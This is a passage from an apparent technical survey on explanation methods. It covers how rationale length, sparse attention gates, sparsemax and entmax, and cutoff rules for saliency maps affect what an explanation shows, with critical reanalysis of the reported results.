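Paranjape and colleagues also report that, when training methods are compared at a fixed budget, more accurate models tend to agree better with human rationales, because a method that finds the relevant sentences improves on both measures. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025) reports a strong correlation of this kind for language models that see only a few examples of a task. These results are compatible with Paranjape and colleagues' sweep, in which the budget itself changes and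 the two measures diverge.

### Results with and without a sparsity term

Paranjape and colleagues trained the same model with either no sparsity term, an L0 penalty, a threshold penalty or the KL prior. Each cell gives the task score and then the F1 agreement with annotated words.

| Dataset | No sparsity term | L0 penalty | Threshold penalty | KL prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 82.8 / 35.7 | 83.1 / 40.9 | 83.3 / 41.6 | 84.7 / 42.7 |
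| MultiRC | 60.1 / 20.8 | 59.7 / 19.9 | 61.7 / 21.7 | 62.1 / 24.9 |
| Movies | 78.2 / 24.6 | 78.6 / 23.5 | 81.8 / 22.8 | 84.0 / 27.5 |
| BoolQ | 62.5 / 8.1 | 62.5 / 8.5 | 63.7 / 10.7 | 65.2 / 12.8 |
| Evidence Inference | 43.0 / 6.1 | 38.9 / 3.4 | 44.7 / 5.1 | 46.3 / 6.9 |

The KL prior led on both measures in every row, but the L0 penalty had a lower task score than no sparsity term on two datasets and lower agreement on three. The team's claim that methods with a sparsity term consistently beat the one without therefore holds for the KL prior but not for the L0 penalty.

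The team suggests that a model does better when a penalty restricts its input because the penalty acts as regularisation, which helps the model generalise to new texts. A simpler explanation is that every model had to answer at test time from the same top-ranked share of sentences, which was 20% for FEVER. Training without a sparsity term does not push a model to work from short selections, so the cut at test time would hurt that model most.

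The learned-target tests support this explanation. On FEVER's validation set, the model whose learned threshold had stopped restricting the mask scored 89.0 with 98% of the sentences, while the model without a sparsity term scored 83.0 with the 20% budget. The two were trained in effectively almost the same way, so most of the 6-point gap probably comes from cutting the text to 20% of its sentences. The table is good evidence about which training method ranks sentences best for a short rationale, but weak evidence that sparsity improves accuracy.

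Human annotations mattered more than the choice of penalty. With the budget still at 20%, adding annotated rationales for a quarter of the training examples raised agreement on FEVER from 42.7 to 63.9 and the task score from 84.7 to 88.8.

### Choosing a length for each text

A global rate may be too long for a review that one blunt phrase settles and too short for a medical abstract that needs several passages. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, tested a way to set the length separately for each text. They worked with finished classifiers and existing scoring methods, such as attention weights and gradients, and did not train masks. Their procedure has four steps:

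1. Score every word and rank the words by importance.
2. Remove the top-ranked words in growing numbers, up to a cap of 10% or 20% of the text.
3. After each removal, measure how far the classifier's output has moved from its output on the full text.
4. Keep the length at which the output moved furthest.

The selections were shorter than the cap, at about 16% instead of 20% on two sets of short texts and 7% instead of 10% on medical abstracts. They were usually a little less sufficient than fixed-length selections at the full cap. On reading-comprehension passages, for example, sufficiency was 0.7 to 0.9 times the fixed-length value, depending on the scoring method.

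Comprehensiveness, which measures how much the model's confidence falls when the rationale is removed, improved mainly on the longer texts. It was 1.0 to 1.5 times the fixed-length value for medical abstracts, but 0.7 to 1.0 times that value for single sentences from film reviews. Some improvement is expected, since step 4 picks the length using a very similar measure.

Chrysostomou and Aletras also doubled the cap, and the result casts doubt on whether the procedure finds the rationale length a text needs. The table gives the average length for rationales that are one continuous passage.

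| Dataset | Cap | Average length chosen | Doubled cap | Average length chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 20% | 15.5% | 40% | 28.4% |
| News articles | 20% | 14.9% | 40% | 31.5% |
| Medical abstracts | 10% | 7.1% | 20% | 13.7% |
| Reading comprehension | 20% | 15.1% | 40% | 28.4% |

Raising the cap roughly doubled the average length on all four datasets. It would have changed little if most texts had already reached the length they needed, so the designer's cap still largely sets the rate.

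Choosing a scoring method for each text raised comprehensiveness more than choosing a length for each text. On reading comprehension, choosing the length raised comprehensiveness from 0.42 to 0.46, while choosing the scoring method raised it to 0.59. On news articles, choosing the length lowered it from 0.28 to 0.27, while choosing the scoring method raised it to 0.41. On every dataset, the most sufficient rationales had a fixed length.

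Individual examples are better evidence for flexible lengths. In the sentence "It's just incredibly dull", a fixed 20% budget highlighted only "incredibly", which doesn't tell a reader whether the review is good or bad. A flexible length with a 40% cap highlighted "incredibly dull". But a fixed 40% budget would also have had room for both words, so the example is stronger evidence that 20% is too little for a six-token sentence than that lengths should vary.

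The argument against a global rate is plausible, but these experiments do not establish it. The flexible rationales were shorter on average than the fixed ones, so the methods differed in average length as well as flexibility. A cleaner test would give both methods the same average length and let only one of them select fewer words in easy texts and more in hard ones.

A sufficiency score might not show which rationale length is right. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) found that the score reflects how the surrounding text affects the prediction. Rationales with good scores were not reliably easier for a model to identify and did not reliably improve classification.

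### How much of a review readers need

All these measures concern the model or its annotators. Shen and colleagues tested the common assumption that the shortest sufficient rationale is the easiest for people to understand. They took 100 film reviews that LimitedInk had classified correctly and extracted rationales 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% as long as each review. Readers saw only the rationale, with ellipses of random length replacing the missing words to hide the review's length. They guessed whether the full review was positive or negative and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

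People should guess better when they see more words, even if those words are chosen at random. To control for this, the team made a control version of every rationale from random stretches of the same review, matching the model's rationales in total length and in the typical number of separate stretches. If a rationale is useful, people should guess better from it than from its control.

Each review had ten versions, and a reader who saw two of them could have pieced the text together. To prevent this, the team divided 200 qualified Amazon Mechanical Turk workers into ten groups and gave each group one version of each review. Every assignment contained five reviews, one at each length. 110 workers took part and completed 1,169 of the 1,400 assignments, which gives about 585 judgements for each combination of length and method.

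At a rationale length of 10%, readers' accuracy was 0.61 with the model's rationales and 0.63 with random words. At greater lengths, readers did better with the model's rationales. The table gives readers' F1 scores.

| Share of review shown | Negative reviews, LimitedInk | Negative reviews, random words | Positive reviews, LimitedInk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
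| 30% | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

Shen and colleagues conclude that the shortest rationales are not the best for human understanding, and that the benefit of extra text starts to level off at around 40%. They contrast this with earlier work on the same reviews, which mostly kept 10% to 30% of the text. Paranjape and colleagues are an exception, with a target of 40%.

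The finding that 10% was too little for this model and these readers looks sound, since scores rose by 17 to 21 points between 10% and 50%. The evidence that the model's rationales were worse than random words at 10% is much weaker. With 585 judgements for each, a gap of 2 points or more would arise by chance about half the time. The team reports a significant difference (p = 0.02), but that test compares which labels readers chose, not how often they were right.

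Some of the rationales at 10% may also have been unreadable. Readers could mark the input as empty, an option meant for data-processing errors. The published precision and recall imply that about one in six answers for the model's 10% rationales was neither "positive" nor "negative". If those readers saw little or no usable text, the low score partly reflects how the system displayed very short selections.

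The 40% figure is also approximate. Scores for negative reviews stopped rising there, but scores for positive reviews rose another 4 points at 50%. The study did not test lengths above 50% or the full review, so it is unclear how close readers came to their best possible scores. Each length also came from a separately trained model, so the 10% model may simply have chosen worse words than the 40% model.

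Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one dataset and one model. An equally important limitation is that they used only reviews the model classified correctly. In those reviews the model's answer and the true answer are the same, so a reader can succeed by understanding the review without learning anything about the model. One of the main reasons to display a rationale is to help people notice when a model is wrong, and the study cannot show which length would help them do that.

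Hiding the rest of the text is also unusual. Most interfaces highlight the rationale and leave the other words visible, so a short highlight hides nothing from the reader. *DxHF* (2025), which describes an interface for comparing long texts, cites a study by Joshi and Vogel in which limiting the number of highlighted words improved reading performance. The two results are compatible because readers may need 40% of a review when they can see nothing else, but much less when the highlight only shows them where to look.

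### Language models and human readers since 2025

Large language models can extract a rationale on request, but its length is harder to control. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a small open language model, for the beer reviews and did not set a rationale length because such models count poorly. It compared Llama's F1 scores with those of the paper's masks at all three targets. For beer appearance, Llama scored 60.2 and the best mask scored 82.7 at the 20% target.

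The formula linking precision and recall gives an estimate of how much text Llama kept. If the team calculated Llama's scores in the same way as those for the masks, they imply a rate of about 10% on appearance, 11% on aroma and 9% on palate, so the fair comparison is with the 10% masks. At that rate, the same masking method scored 57.7 on appearance, slightly below Llama, but still beat Llama by 7 points on aroma and 12 on palate. When the team gave Llama two worked examples instead of fine-tuning it, the implied rate was about 20% and precision was 13% to 18%, roughly what random words would achieve.

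Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length*, compared language models with people who had highlighted web pages for their own use. Each of the 120 documents had at least 12 readers. The models ranked all the sentences in a document by importance, and the top 20% counted as kept. The study shows that an equal rate is not always enough for a fair comparison, although these selections are not rationales because they don't explain a prediction.

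Readers tend to highlight early sentences and long ones, so a method that keeps only the start of a document seems to agree with them, even at the same 20% budget. To remove this advantage, Nakayashiki and Watanabe compared each highlighted sentence with unhighlighted sentences of similar position and length in the same document. GPT-5.4 kept 38.4% of the highlighted sentences and 19.9% of the matched unhighlighted ones. The difference almost disappeared for the method that keeps the start of the document. The comparison left out 38% of the highlighted sentences because they had no suitable match.

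With each document weighted equally, GPT-5.4's advantage was 19.6 percentage points. An individual human reader, scored against the other readers on the same budget, had an advantage of 18.2 points, and a word-counting method from 1958 had an advantage of 8.8. Rewording the prompt could change the result by a factor of two, so a language model's rationale depends on the prompt as well as on the target rate.

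The models agreed with each other more than readers might expect from these figures. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 shared about 63% of the sentences they kept. A follow-up on the same documents, *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026), extends the comparison to 18 models and 2,523 sets of reader highlights, again with a 20% budget. Agreement between models at a fixed rate is therefore a poor substitute for a test with people.

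Other recent work fixes the number of highlighted words instead of their share of the text. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) highlights the five most important tokens, because people often focus on a few causes of an event rather than all of them. The findings held with three and nine tokens, numbers based on research into short-term memory. A fixed count suits a reader's limited attention, but the rate then varies widely with the length of the text. Five words are more than a quarter of an 18-word sentence and 1% of a 500-word review.

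Length also complicates comparisons between highlights and written explanations. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) tests how well different explanations let someone predict a model's answers. Its explanations built from single tokens average 10 words, and its longest type averages about 46, so a difference in how well they support prediction could come from the format or from the amount of information. In product recommendations, *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) found no clear link between an explanation's length and people's choices, although its data do not rule out a moderate one.

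For some tasks, highlighting may not be enough at any target rate. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of fake-review detection, participants found highlighted words inadequate on their own and wanted them combined with a written explanation of why the words mattered. Still, people in *HoT* (2025) checked language models' answers faster when the supporting facts were highlighted. The paper also cites earlier evidence that poor highlights make people less accurate, which is a risk whatever the length of the highlights.

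## Sparse attention patterns in transformers

A mask over attention links controls which words can pass information to each other inside the network. Unlike a rationale, it leaves every word in place.

In a transformer, each attention head computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of token A's query and token B's key is a score for how much A should read from B. The softmax function turns A's scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and A receives the weighted average of the values. No softmax weight is exactly zero, so A receives a little from every token it can read. A link mask assigns a 0 or a 1 to each pair of tokens, and a 0 stops B's value from reaching A through that head. Language models let a token read only from itself and earlier tokens, so a text of 64 tokens has 2,080 possible links per head. The smallest GPT-2 has 144 heads, so it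 has about 300,000 possible links for a text of that length.

### Removing links from a trained language model

Draye and colleagues start from a finished language model and continue its training with a gate on every link. Their method has five steps:

1. For each pair of tokens, the program passes the score through a sigmoid, which gives the probability that the gate is open.
2. It draws a 0 or a 1 with that probability, using the Gumbel-softmax relaxation.
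3. It computes the usual softmax weights and multiplies each one by its gate. The weights of the open links do not grow to make up for the closed ones.
4. It adds up the gate probabilities over all pairs, heads and layers. The total is the expected number of links, which training tries to lower.
5. A Lagrange multiplier holds the loss on predicting the next token at a ceiling close to the original model's loss.

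The gates need no new parameters because they use the same queries and keys as the softmax. Softmax only compares a token's scores with each other, so a token whose scores are all −3 still distributes a total weight of 1. Each of its gates, however, would be open with a probability of only 5%, so the head might pass on nothing to that token.

In the attention maps of the original GPT-2, later layers put a large share of their attention on the marker that opens the text, which makes the marker look important although it has no content. In the sparse version, that share dropped sharply after the third layer and was about zero from the sixth layer on.

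The designer sets a ceiling on the loss, and training determines the activation rate. The ceiling was 3.50 for GPT-2, whose original loss was 3.48, and 2.29 for OLMo-7B, whose original was 2.25. Both models finished within 0.01 of their ceilings, so they predict text slightly worse than the originals. In OLMo's training, the pressure towards sparsity was still rising slowly while the loss stayed at the ceiling, so the final activation rate may depend partly on when training stops. OLMo's training stopped after 400,000 steps and 14 days on one processor.

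The models keep similar percentages of links, but the amounts of attention differ greatly because the texts differ in length. The last column of the table is an estimate. Its lower figure assumes that the percentage is of the links a token is allowed to use, and its higher figure assumes that it is of all token pairs.

| Model | Tokens per text | Links kept | Links per token in each head |
|---|---|---|---|
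| GPT-2 | 64 | 0.22% | 0.07–0.14 |
| OLMo-7B | 512 | 0.44% | 1.1–2.3 |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 8,192 | about 0.4% | 16–33 |

An average GPT-2 head attends to nothing for most tokens, while a LLaMA head with almost the same rate as OLMo's attends to 16 or more positions per token. A rate of 0.4% can therefore mean different degrees of simplicity. The LLaMA test was a preliminary check of whether sparse models can still find facts in long texts. The sparse model scored 91.9% and 92.2% on two retrieval tasks, compared with 91.8% and 92.5% for a dense model with the same extra training.

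Draye and colleagues trained two small transformers, one sparse and one ordinary, to add two-digit numbers. The sparse one learned a readable attention pattern in which each digit of the answer reads from the two digits it must add, and a later layer reads the carry only when there is one. The ordinary one also adds correctly, but it spreads information over all positions, and its attention maps show no such procedure.

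### What the smaller circuits measure

A circuit is a set of components that accounts for one particular behaviour. To find circuits, Draye and colleagues use pairs of prompts. In one pair, the first prompt describes demonstrations that "lasted from the year 1363 to 13", so the model should continue with a number above 63. The second prompt changes the first year to 1301. The team replaces one head's activations at a time with those from the second prompt and records how far the model's preference for a correct answer falls. They rank the heads by this drop, keep the top ones and freeze the rest. The circuit's size is the smallest number of heads that preserves 90% of the preference. They then repeat this for individual links.

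The sparse models' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links. In a separate example, GPT-2 had to copy a letter from a repeated sequence. The sparse model needed 9 heads and the original needed 61, a larger reduction than on any of the other tasks.

The reduction in heads is more informative than the reduction in links. In a 64-token text, the original GPT-2 has about 300,000 links that could belong to a circuit, while the sparse version has about 660 to 1,300 active ones. Some of the reduction in links therefore comes from having fewer links to choose from. Both models have 144 heads, and the reduction in heads was much smaller.

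To compare the models fairly, the team froze components in two ways, by setting them to zero or to their average, and used whichever gave the smaller circuit for each model. Ranking the components over a whole task instead of a single prompt gave similar results. But the team compared the sparse models' circuits with those of the original models, which had not had the extra training. GPT-2's extra training lasted 1.2 million steps, and some of the difference could come from that instead of the gates. Only the LLaMA test had a dense model with matching training, and it measured accuracy, not circuits.

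A second, more detailed analysis approximates the network's feed-forward layers with a stand-in made of many "features", most of which are off at any time, and traces how attention carries the influence of one feature to another. Over ten prompts, explaining 90% of this influence took 16.1 times fewer links and 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse GPT-2 than in the original. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried 80% of the influence from the features for "large" to the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original. Closed links have exactly zero influence, so the program can skip them, which cut the computation for each prompt from several hours to several minutes.

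### Checking links against a known answer

A researcher can write down the correct set of links for a simulated game, but nobody knows it for a language model. In *SPARTAN*, Lei, Schölkopf and Posner (2024) developed the gates that Draye and colleagues later used, and tested them in such simulations. SPARTAN is a world model, a network that predicts what a scene will look like a moment later. Each token represents one object, and an open gate means that one object affects another's next state. For example, two billiard balls need a link when they are about to collide but not when they are far apart.

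A map of one layer can miss indirect influence. Suppose C reads from B in the first layer, and D reads from C in the second. Neither layer has a link from B to D, but D's output can depend on B. To catch such cases, SPARTAN counts paths through all the layers:

(A_L + I) · … · (A₂ + I) · (A₁ + I)

Here A₁ to A_L are the grids of gates in each layer, and I is the identity matrix, representing each token carrying its own information forward. An entry above zero means at least one path connects the two objects. SPARTAN penalises the number of paths, while Draye and colleagues penalise the number of links in each layer. A language model with few links can therefore still pass information along chains that no single map shows.

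The table gives the average number of differences between the learned links and the reference links, so lower is better. Pong and CREATE are simulations with known links. For traffic, the reference links are human judgements about which vehicles matter to a driver. Lei, Schölkopf and Posner call these judgements subjective.

| Scene | SPARTAN | Ordinary transformer with a threshold | One fixed graph for all moments |
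|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 1.51 | 6.37 | 5.42 |
| CREATE (balls, ladders, cannons) | 1.17 | 6.29 | 8.77 |
| Traffic | 6.84 | 10.6 | not applicable |

SPARTAN produced a cleaner map than the ordinary transformer and predicted about as accurately. The comparison gave the ordinary transformer an advantage, because the team picked the threshold that best matched the references, which is impossible when the right answer is unknown. Thresholds can fail because a soft-attention model needs only some weight on the relevant object, and nothing in its training keeps the weights on irrelevant objects lower.

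The team also removed objects that should not affect the prediction. In traffic scenes, this changed the ordinary transformer's error by 33% on average and SPARTAN's by less than 22%. But SPARTAN had a considerable advantage over a language model, because each token in the simulations stood for one identifiable thing. The team had separated the objects in advance using correct outlines.

### A target rate for game-playing policies

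The same gates can also work with a chosen target. Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization*, trained networks to play video games and penalised the squared difference between the share of open paths and a target of 5%. Because the target applies to paths, the share of open links can be much higher. If information passes through three sets of gates and each keeps the same share of links, 5% of the paths corresponds to about 37% of the links in each set, ignoring the direct connections around them.

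The networks trained on 200 levels of each game and then played new ones. The table gives the average score over ten training runs for an attention network with and without the gates.

| Game | Without gates, practice levels | Without gates, new levels | With gates, practice levels | With gates, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodgeball | 5.33 | 3.85 | 13.24 | 10.95 |
| Bigfish | 14.42 | 11.32 | 26.51 | 21.61 |
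| Maze | 5.78 | 4.88 | 9.77 | 5.41 |
| Coinrun | 9.68 | 8.42 | 9.51 | 8.84 |

In Dodgeball and Bigfish, most of the gated network's advantage on new levels was already present on the practice levels. The gates seem to have helped the network learn the game, though Horsch and colleagues present the higher scores on new levels as better generalisation. In Maze, the gated network's score fell by 45% on new levels, compared with only 16% for the ungated network. Coinrun is the clearest case of better generalisation, because the two networks scored about equally on the practice levels and the gated one's score fell less on new levels.

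Every level of sparsity the team tested helped in Dodgeball, where a player mostly reacts to what is nearby. Sparsity helped much less in Maze, where the right move depends on most of the picture. A wide range of target activation rates worked, but the team knows of no efficient way to find the best one.

They also tried a soft mask on the pixels, which scored 4.86 on new Dodgeball levels and 4.49 on new Maze levels. Their explanation is that a pixel mask depends on the whole picture and can fail when the picture is unfamiliar, while each gate in the first layer depends on only two tokens. Example maps fit this explanation. On an unseen Dodgeball level, the gated network attended to the area the player was facing, while the network with the pixel mask attended to places with no apparent meaning.

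### Exact zeros from sparsemax and entmax

Sparsemax, like gates, can remove links. It replaces softmax with a function that subtracts a threshold from every score and sets negative results to zero. The threshold is the value that makes the remaining weights sum to 1. For scores of 1.0, 0.6 and −0.5, softmax gives weights of 0.53, 0.35 and 0.12. Sparsemax uses a threshold of 0.3 and gives 0.7, 0.3 and 0.

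Sparsemax has no target rate, so the number of zeros depends on how far apart the scores are. *On Controllable Sparse Alternatives to Softmax* (Laha, Chemmengath and colleagues, 2018) adds a setting λ that divides the scores by 1 − λ before applying sparsemax. With λ at 0.5, the scores in the example double and the weights become 0.9, 0.1 and 0. With λ at two thirds, only the first link remains. Raising λ makes the pattern sparser, but the designer cannot specify a share of links to keep, such as 10%. Entmax has a similar setting, α, which gives softmax at 1 and sparsemax at 2. The weights from these functions sum to 1, so every token keeps at least one link in every head. They therefore cannot reach the sparse GPT-2's rate, and neither can top-k selection.

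In *Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP*, Zohra, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested entmax on CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions, without retraining it. CLIP's last layers mix information from across the picture, which makes it poor at locating objects. The team replaced softmax with entmax (α = 1.2) in the last layer and measured how well CLIP's labels for small patches matched the outlines of objects. The overlap scores below are for two sizes of CLIP on Pascal VOC, a set of annotated photographs.

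| Attention in the last layer | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 13.4 | 6.1 |
| Random removal of as many links as entmax removes | 13.4 | 6.1 |
| Softmax with sharper weights | 19.4 | 8.9 |
| Entmax | 21.8 | 10.9 |

Removing links at random had no effect, so the gain depends on which links are removed rather than how many. But sharpening the softmax, which never produces exact zeros, achieved 72% of entmax's gain in the smaller model and 59% in the larger one. Most of the improvement on these photographs therefore came from concentrating attention, and exact zeros added the rest.

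Sparsity helped only where attention was too diffuse. Some variants of CLIP compare the patches' values with each other instead of comparing queries with keys. In the smaller model, this comparison concentrated attention on the right object even with softmax, and it scored 45.3 on higher-resolution versions of the photographs. Entmax lowered that score to 42.5 because it cut useful links. Zohra and colleagues also found that stronger sparsity reduced the gains. *Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization* (2019) reported a similar limit, since performance collapsed unless the top layer of the decoder was exempt from sparsemax.

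Attention maps that locate objects better do not necessarily explain predictions better. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (Meister, Lazov and colleagues, 2021) tested sparse attention as an explanation in small text classifiers. Attention in these networks selects internal positions, one per word, and readers take a high weight to mean that the word at that position mattered. The paper measured how widely the influence on each position was spread across words, from 0 (a single word) to 1 (all words equally). The averages ranged from 0.48 to 0.93 with softmax and from 0.46 to 0.91 with sparsemax, so even a map with only one highly weighted position would point to a mixture of words.

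They then raised λ step by step on film reviews. As attention became sparser, it agreed less with gradient-based measures of which words mattered. The team acknowledges that those measures are not a true record of the model's reasons, but the decline does not support the idea that sparser attention is a better guide to those reasons.

Meister and colleagues also report that the influence of the input words became more spread out as sparsity increased, but their published correlations between λ and that spread are negative, from −0.41 to −0.94. A larger λ means more sparsity, so these figures imply the opposite, and the result is unclear. They also cite work by Treviso and Martins in which sparse attention made explanations more useful, so the evidence from small text models is mixed.

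### Easier to understand or easier to draw

Unlike a faint line on an ordinary attention map, a closed gate guarantees that no value passed between two tokens through that head. An analyst can therefore rule out most routes before starting. In the experiments of Draye and colleagues, this made an analysis practical that would otherwise have taken hours per prompt. In SPARTAN's simulations, the remaining links were also mostly correct.

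An open gate shows that information passed through a link but does not identify that information. Each link in GPT-2 carries 64 numbers, and in the "opposite of large" example the team needed the separate feature analysis to work out what those numbers represented. Penalizing the number of links also does not limit how much information each link carries or how complicated the feed-forward layers become.

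*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a case where complexity moved elsewhere in this way. The SoLU activation function made individual neurons easier to interpret by suppressing all but the strongest. But the suppressed neurons still carried mixtures of many concepts at low strength, and a later normalisation step amplified them again. Meister and colleagues suspect that a network with sparse attention may similarly spread information over more positions when it has fewer links to read from. Neither example shows that complexity moved elsewhere in the sparse GPT-2, but counting links would not reveal it if it had.

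The survey concludes that sparse training makes models easier to analyse but not immediately understandable. It proposes a more direct test of understanding, in which people predict a model's behaviour on new inputs with and without an explanation. The experiments with GPT-2, SPARTAN, video games and CLIP measured circuits, links, scores and object locations, so they don't show how much a sparse map helps a person. Draye and colleagues warn against treating sparse circuits as complete explanations.

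Which model the map describes also matters. The most important heads in the sparse and original GPT-2 overlapped by 40–50%. This is hard to judge without knowing how many heads the team compared, since two random sets of 60 heads out of 144 would share 42% on average. For individual links, the overlap was 5–10%, against 2–5% for randomly matched heads. Draye and colleagues expected this, because they aim to reorganise the computation into a simpler form, not to preserve it. Users of the sparse model can study its circuits directly, but those circuits are weak evidence of how the original model reaches the same answers.

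## How thresholding and smoothing change what a map shows

A target rate controls the mask inside the network, but readers usually see a processed copy. Researchers often rescale the mask's values, enlarge it to the size of the picture, blur it and highlight only the positions above a cutoff. These steps can make the highlighted share of the picture much larger or smaller than the activation rate.

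### Four cutoff rules for one map

Take a soft map with ten positions, listed from strongest to weakest:

0.9, 0.8, 0.45, 0.4, 0.35, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.05, 0.05

The values add up to 3.5, so the activation rate is 35%. The table shows how much of the map each of four rules would highlight. The last column gives the results of the same rules for a nearly binary map, with three positions at 0.97, 0.96 and 0.95 and the other seven at 0.03.

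| Rule | Lowest value shown, soft map | Area shown, soft map | Area shown, nearly binary map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% | 30% |
| Above the map's mean | 0.4 | 40% | 30% |
| At least a fifth of the maximum | 0.3 | 60% | 30% |
| Fewest positions that hold 60% of the total | 0.45 | 30% | 20% |

For the soft map, the displayed area ranges from 20% to 60% depending on the rule, and no rule gives 35%. One position equals the mean exactly, so changing the rule from "above the mean" to "at least the mean" would increase the displayed area from 40% to 50%.

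Researchers choose the cutoff for a map in different ways. In *Interpretable deep learning for nuclear deformation in heavy ion collisions*, Pang, Zhou and Wang (2019) used the map's mean as the cutoff when studying a network that estimates the shape of atomic nuclei. Researchers working on object localization usually rescale each map and then threshold it at 0.2, according to Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*.

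The last three rules adapt to each map, so they can hide the trained rate completely. If every value in the soft map were a tenth as large, the activation rate would be 3.5%, but these rules would highlight exactly the same positions, while the fixed cutoff of 0.5 would highlight nothing. If training met a low target by scaling down the whole mask, a figure made with a relative cutoff would therefore look the same as before.

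Pang and colleagues then average the on-or-off maps from many similar inputs, giving more weight to inputs whose prediction barely changes when they are masked. A value of 0.7 in the averaged map means roughly that the position's value was above the mean of the input's own map for 70% of the inputs, not that the network gave the position a weight of 0.7.

### Why nearly binary masks are less sensitive

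In the nearly binary map, every cutoff between 0.03 and 0.95 selects the same three positions. More generally, if every value lies within 0.05 of either 0 or 1, any cutoff between 0.05 and 0.95 gives the same mask, and its area is within 5 percentage points of the activation rate. For such maps, the target rate therefore controls how large an area readers see selected.

The exception is the rule that keeps 60% of the total, which can drop part of a binary mask because all the "on" positions have the same value. If three positions are exactly 1, the rule keeps two of them, and which two is arbitrary.

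A simple way to test how much a map depends on the cutoff is to plot the displayed area as the cutoff rises. Raising the cutoff can only remove positions, so if the area stays the same, the mask does too. The drop in area between two cutoffs is the share of positions with values between them. For the soft map, the area falls from 60% at a cutoff of 0.25 to 20% at 0.75, so whether 40% of the positions appear depends on the cutoff. For the nearly binary map, the area doesn't change between these cutoffs.

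By the same calculation, a mask that exactly matched the Beta target of Formby and colleagues would show 49% of the picture at a cutoff of 0.1, 27% at 0.5 and 10% at 0.9. The choice of cutoff matters because the target allows soft edges.

*Image-Intrinsic Priors for Integrated Circuit Defect Detection and Novel Class Discovery* (2025) uses a similar test to choose the cutoff for finding defects on computer chips. It lowers the cutoff in small steps, for example 64 of them, and counts the separate regions at each step. The count stays stable for a while, then fluctuates as ordinary background passes the cutoff. The method picks the lowest cutoff in the stable range.

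A mask can be stable across thresholds and still mark the wrong region. In *Threshold Matters in WSSS*, Lee, Kim and Shim (2022) point out that a wide gap between high and low values makes the choice of cutoff unimportant, but the map may then cover only the most distinctive part of an object at any cutoff. They therefore also want the values inside the object to be even.

### The best cutoff differs between pictures

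Most of the evidence comes from weakly supervised localisation, in which researchers train a classifier on image labels alone and then use its heatmaps to find the objects. They judge a cutoff by how well its mask matches the object, so the cutoff they rate best may not be the one that best explains the prediction.

*DiffuMask* (2023) measured the best cutoff for different kinds of object. Wu, Zhao and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures per class with the image generator Stable Diffusion and thresholded its maps of attention between a word and the picture. The best cutoff was about 0.48 for bottles and 0.39 for dogs. However, the reference outlines came from another network, so these cutoffs give the best match between two networks on synthetic pictures.

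Lee and colleagues found that the best cutoff varied widely across real photographs with outlines drawn by people, even within one class. For pictures of dogs, it was often far from the single value of 0.15 that they applied to the whole dataset. The best cutoff varied similarly in a sample of 8,278 pictures from COCO, a larger collection.

They trace the problem to the classifier's score, which averages responses over the whole picture. A strong response to a dog's face can produce the same score as a weak response spread over the dog and its surroundings. The face-only map needs a low cutoff to reveal the rest of the dog, while the spread-out map needs a high one to exclude the surroundings. A penalty on a mask's mean value leaves the same ambiguity.

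Maps for dining tables usually had one very strong spot, so their best cutoff was much lower than the global one. For televisions, the best cutoff varied so much between pictures that Lee and colleagues considered any single value meaningless. *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* (2025) shows the same problem in radar images. The best of three cutoffs differed between images. In one example, a cutoff at 45% of the maximum fitted the object, while one at 30% included too much background.

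Lee and colleagues trained a second network to output values near 1 on the object and near 0 elsewhere, so that the cutoff would matter less. The overlap between its masks and the human outlines was 72.2%, compared with 66.3% for the original maps after the same refinement, and this overlap was less sensitive to the cutoff. About half of the gain came from giving the network the correct labels for each picture, and a method for explaining predictions could not rely on having those labels.

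### How much a better cutoff helps

Choosing a separate cutoff for each picture seems to help less than improving the map. *Background Activation Suppression for Weakly Supervised Object Localization and Semantic Segmentation* (2023) trains a generator to produce a map for each picture, with a penalty on the map's area, so its maps are learned masks. The method chooses each picture's cutoff by trying several, feeding the resulting binary masks back into the network, and keeping the cutoff whose mask gives the lowest training loss.

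The table gives the overlap with human outlines, in percent. CAM, or class activation mapping, is the standard heatmap in this field.

| Map | One cutoff for all pictures | A cutoff for each picture |
|---|---|---|
| CAM | 48.8 | 49.5 |
| Learned map with an area penalty | 57.7 | 57.8 |

The learned map gained almost nothing from separate cutoffs, which the paper attributes to the map having few uncertain values. Replacing CAM with the learned map gained 8.9 points, while choosing CAM's cutoffs separately gained only 0.7. Separate cutoffs may be able to help more than these results show, because the method selects them without seeing the outlines and won't always find the best one.

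A shared cutoff can also make one method look better than another. In published results, accuracy at locating birds had risen from 49.4% for CAM to 62.3% for a later method. Choe and colleagues retested CAM and five of its successors on three networks and three datasets, using measures that do not depend on a fixed cutoff. CAM averaged 63.8%, and the best successor averaged 64.0%.

Some later methods produced maps that covered more of the object but did not match it any better at the best cutoff. At a fixed cutoff, the larger highlighted area could look like an improvement. Earlier studies also differed in their training settings and in how many annotated pictures they used for tuning, which contributed to the apparent progress.

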